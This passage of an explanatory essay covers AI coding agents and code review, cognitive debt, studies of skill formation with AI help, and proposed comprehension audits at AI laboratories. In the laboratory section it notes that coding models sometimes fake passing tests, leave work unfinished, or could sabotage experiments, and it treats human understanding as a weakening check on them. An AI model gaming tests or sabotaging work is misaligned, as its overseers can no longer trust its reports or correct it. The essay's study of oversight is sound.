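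Woodruff draws the opposite conclusion from Chen and Stratton's results. Firms submit about a third more pull requests, and the paper's model implies that these are of lower quality, but bug reports haven't increased. He concludes that review is working as intended, and that the delay comes from reviewers catching faults and sending the work back.

Chen and Stratton's August version gives him some support, since a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while the pull requests stayed the same size. That would suggest that the drafts got worse.

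Some firms may also have made their rules stricter. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule slows the approval of good code too. Bug reports could also have stayed stable because the agents' code had few serious faults to begin with, even if reviewers caught very little. To settle the question, researchers would need to count how many of the requested revisions fixed real faults.

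Review time includes both waiting in a queue and reading the change, but only reading can find faults. A team can therefore shorten the wait without making changes less safe. Smaller changes, more people who know each part of the code and automatic approval of low-risk changes, as at Meta, can all shorten the queue without taking time away from difficult reviews.

Another option is to accept fewer changes. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This saves the maintainers time, but they will lose some good contributions from strangers.

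Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's five-year simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures depend on assumptions about future tools that nobody can test yet. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by setting targets for merge time or approving more changes automatically. Either would shorten the time to approval, but so would better tests or clearer changes, so a team also needs to track escaped defects to see whether quality is suffering.

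### Other limits on output

Even if review were instant, writing ten times as much code wouldn't produce ten times as much useful software. Suppose the shop's export takes ten working days: three to decide what it should do, four to write it, one to review it, and two to test and release it. If agents wrote the code instantly, the export would still take six days. Removing review would save only one more, and deciding what to build would then take three of the remaining five days.

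In a post about an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish also lists requirements, design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination between teams as possible limits on output. It suggests that some firms put the time they save into testing or old maintenance problems, which may be valuable without adding features. Others, it suggests, give agents mostly low-risk work, so faster coding has little effect on the projects that matter most to customers.

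Fast coding can also make teams less careful about what they build. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to choose work carefully because engineers' time was expensive, but now "that gate is gone". Gill sells review software, so he has a reason to emphasize review as the remaining check. But reviewing a feature nobody needs takes as long as reviewing a useful one, and rejecting a poor idea at the specification stage avoids that work.

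AI may also speed up some of these other stages. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks in processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. By that standard, an agent could probably write the release notes for the export, but it would be less likely to have been told that the support team has promised a large customer no changes before the end of the financial year.

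Finally, the software needs people who want to use it. Demirer and colleagues examined new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

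Many of these apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell directly to other businesses. A feature that existing customers have requested is much more likely to be used, so a shorter review queue could benefit those customers sooner.

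## Whether people understand what they approve

A team can approve more changes to its program without understanding the code any better. Understanding a change means being able to say what the code will do in untested cases, why it works that way and what else depends on it.

For example, a company account at the shop might change owners while an export link is still valid. The new owner, not the old one, can then download the file, because `link_is_valid` checks who owns the account at the time of the download. A reviewer who has seen passing tests and an empty list of findings could approve this code without knowing which owner can download the file.

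### Cognitive debt

*Cognitive debt* builds up when a team's knowledge of its code falls behind the code. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

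*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) measures the gap in a team's understanding against the work the team has to do, now or later. By that definition, the shop needs to know why "My orders" hides cancelled orders, because the next person to tidy up `list_orders` may otherwise show them to every customer. It doesn't need to know every line of the code that draws the export button.

Teams had this problem long before AI, but models can make it grow faster. Storey argues that people learn at least part of how code works by writing it by hand, but may not when they accept generated code. Missing knowledge is also harder to notice than messy code, because it becomes obvious only when somebody has to change or explain something. Storey's warning signs include changes with unexpected results and a system that only one or two people understand. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in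 Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026) said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they programmed with AI.

Code review used to reduce some of this debt, but many reviewers at Microsoft now find it less useful for mentoring. Storey also recommends holding walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and writing down the reasons for each important decision. Having a model write the explanations is risky because the team can mistake having documentation for understanding the code.

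### What people learn when a model writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request, and the other had none. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

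According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
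|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

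The first and fourth groups both had the assistant write the code. The fourth group then asked the assistant questions until they understood the result, which took less than five extra minutes. But that group had only two people, far too few to show that the questions made the difference, and they may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke agrees that people learn less from a task they hand to a model, but thinks the experiment understates the benefits. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old, and half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping its code by hand. Excluding them, the AI group was 25% faster. He also points out that an engineer who learns 75% as much from each task but completes twice as many learns 1.5 times as much in total.

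This is a fair point about the engineer's skills, but it doesn't remove the cognitive debt. If the amount of code has also doubled, the share of it that the engineer knows is 75% of what it was.

Later experiments tested whether people understand code they have just produced. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one small Java method by hand and another with a chat model. For a third method, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods and asked people to find them:

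| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The loss from using the model was small. People spent about ten minutes less writing and half a minute more searching. But those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. One participant recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done."

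A person approving an executor's diff is probably closest to the last row, since they know what the code should do but had no part in writing it. The comparison isn't exact, because the unseen code had five faults rather than four and came from other sources. But the result fits the idea that people lose more by taking no part in the coding than by having a model help.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Each of 54 computer science students built a small web game with one of the two. The agent's users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The agent's users started from better code, which seems to have made up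 for knowing it less well.

The seven people who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. Both groups were small, and the file-by-file group had also done better on a web programming test before they started. Even so, they averaged less than the chatbot's users, so reviewing each file didn't fully replace writing the code.

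Some results are less worrying. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though such a small study could easily miss a moderate one. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomized trial of 54 people, found the largest learning gains with an AI tool that withheld complete solutions and had learners run and debug their own code. But *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant gains only when students could still use AI during the test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that controlled studies are too small to show what is happening across the workforce, while data on AI use at work don't measure learning. Nobody has yet followed a software team for years to see what its members still know.

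### Why this matters most at AI laboratories

A fault in the shop's export affects the shop's customers, but a fault in the code an AI laboratory uses to train or test a model can affect the model and every product that uses it. The fault may go unnoticed, and if someone does find it, the laboratory may have to retrain the model to remove it. Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, so checks that apply only at public release come too late to address some of the risk.

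Models that write code sometimes fake a passing test or leave work unfinished, and they could in principle sabotage an experiment. A person who reads and understands the code is one of the few checks that doesn't rely on another model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this check is weakening because models produce more than people can follow, even when an expert could understand each piece.

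The laboratories' latest figures measure different things, so they don't rank the companies:

| Company | What AI writes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Supervise, correct and approve the 26% of research and development work that Claude "leads" (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | About 80% of code | No comparable figure |
| Google | 75% of new code | Review the generated code |
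| Google DeepMind | 91.3% of code changes (September 2026) | Steer or contribute to 88.1% of changes submitted for merging |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bodkin and colleagues. The company-wide figure for Google comes from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. DeepMind reported its figures in October, and they appear in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI is now improving itself.

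DeepMind's 88.1% measures how often people steered the AI, not whether they read its code. According to Huxiu, the other 11.9% are changes that an AI completed with fewer than three rounds of human instructions. An engineer who typed "still failing, try again" three times and never opened the code would therefore count as having steered the change, while one who gave a single instruction and then read every line would not.

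Some staff at AI companies say they now read little or no code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people there now have to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has written, though they still read code themselves one or two model generations ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they don't understand why. These are individual remarks, and nobody knows how many colleagues would agree.

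Other checks are replacing reading. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, puts Anthropic at the third step of his scale of AI adoption. At that step, automatic reviews check the code, the company controls what goes into the agents, and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth step, which he says Anthropic is moving towards, Claude starts most of the agents. Neither step includes checking whether anyone understands the result.

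Outside assessments haven't filled this gap. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion on that subject. One weakness was a staff survey about using the model, which had problems with its sample size and questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic for October 2026 concerned how much AI accelerates research.

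Epoch AI studied the output of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors had about 8% of their working days in which they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates came from AI models, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. Still, engineers who merge that much code in a day can't have much time to study it.

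### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering work and question the people responsible for it to test their understanding, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work could be one experiment or hundreds of pull requests that share a purpose.

The auditors first study the code, plans and results without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The laboratory chooses the participants, but the auditors can also require others who played an important part to attend. Participants may use an AI tool to find and display a file, but they must answer the questions themselves. For each important aspect, at least one participant must be able to answer.

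The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, reasons for decisions | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole knows |

The paper includes a fictional example, drafted by Claude Fable and edited by the authors, that shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program ignores runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores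 with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped before its safety test could therefore get the median safety score and be selected as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit.

After a failure, the team stops developing that work and the laboratory holds back every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. If a group fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know. Missing the meeting brings the same restrictions as failing, until the meeting takes place.

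The audits only sample the work, so they can miss rare problems. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

With 17 audits a quarter, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if 25% of the work would fail, but only 58% if 5% would. To find rarer failures, auditors also need warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have become less frequent.

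### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in 2,135 public AI projects from 224 organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature. The true share is certainly higher, because many tools leave none.

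A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of regular contributors:

| Month | No AI trace, all PRs equal | AI trace, all PRs equal | No AI trace, weighted | AI trace, weighted |
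|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 82.1% | 71.4% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| December 2025 | 80.0% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| February 2026 | 79.8% | 61.9% | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| April 2026 | 78.5% | 70.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% |

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two projects have ten contributors each. One merges 900 AI-written pull requests and reviews 60% of them, and the other merges 100 and reviews 90%. The overall review rate is 63% if every pull request counts equally and 75% if every contributor does. So a few busy projects with little review probably account for much of the gap, and the typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-written changes about as often as other changes. People may still be using the unreviewed code from the busy projects.

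The rate of review comments fell much more clearly. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 on changes with traces of AI and 1.8 on the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention, which is plausible, but the regular contributors were also submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that growth would have cut the rate to 35% of its old level, almost the same as the 36% measured for changes with traces of AI. Reviewers may therefore have been putting in about as much effort as before, spread over far more code.

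Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so some of the changes may be routine updates by ordinary scripts.

These figures, like silent approvals, don't show whether the reviewers understood the code, and the paper uses them only to suggest where an audit might be worthwhile.

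### Objections to testing people

No laboratory has tried these audits yet, so the hours given here are estimates. A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. The laboratory's staff would spend about seven hours on each audit, which a large laboratory can easily spare.

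The larger burden is the time people would need to understand their work well enough to pass the audits. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day have to spend 20% of their time studying their code, which in a team of ten equals two full-time jobs. A laboratory racing its competitors would be tempted to lower the standard, so Bodkin and colleagues want regulators to eventually make the audits mandatory.

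Teams could also rehearse for the meeting. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and participants have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished. Someone who studies the code for three days beforehand may still pass. What they learned is useful, but they didn't know it when they approved the work.

A more basic objection is that nobody fully understood large systems before AI either. Storey accepts this and says a team needs only enough shared knowledge to change its system safely. The audits use the same standard, since different people can answer different questions. But AI has made it faster to add code that nobody on the team has thought through.

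A model can explain the code whenever people ask, so perhaps they no longer need this knowledge themselves. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that agents will hold the engineering knowledge while people hold the knowledge of the organization. The shop could partly work this way, with a model tracing what `list_orders` does and the manager knowing what customers should see. So far there is little evidence that such explanations work well. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help didn't improve people's scores on code questions and increased their mental workload without their noticing, although most scores were too high to leave much room for improvement. A laboratory would have the further problem of relying on a model's explanation to judge a model's work.

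Others argue that checking what software does matters more than reading its code, and they are partly right. Even people who had just written a short method by hand missed more than a tenth of the faults that Oertel and colleagues planted, and a good test might have caught them all. Passing an audit also doesn't prove that the work is sound. In the paper's second fictional example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he understands what he did and can discuss its weaknesses.

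But somebody has to decide which behaviour to check. In the first example, a simple test with an unfinished run would have exposed the fault. Nobody wrote one because the team believed the program already ignored such runs.
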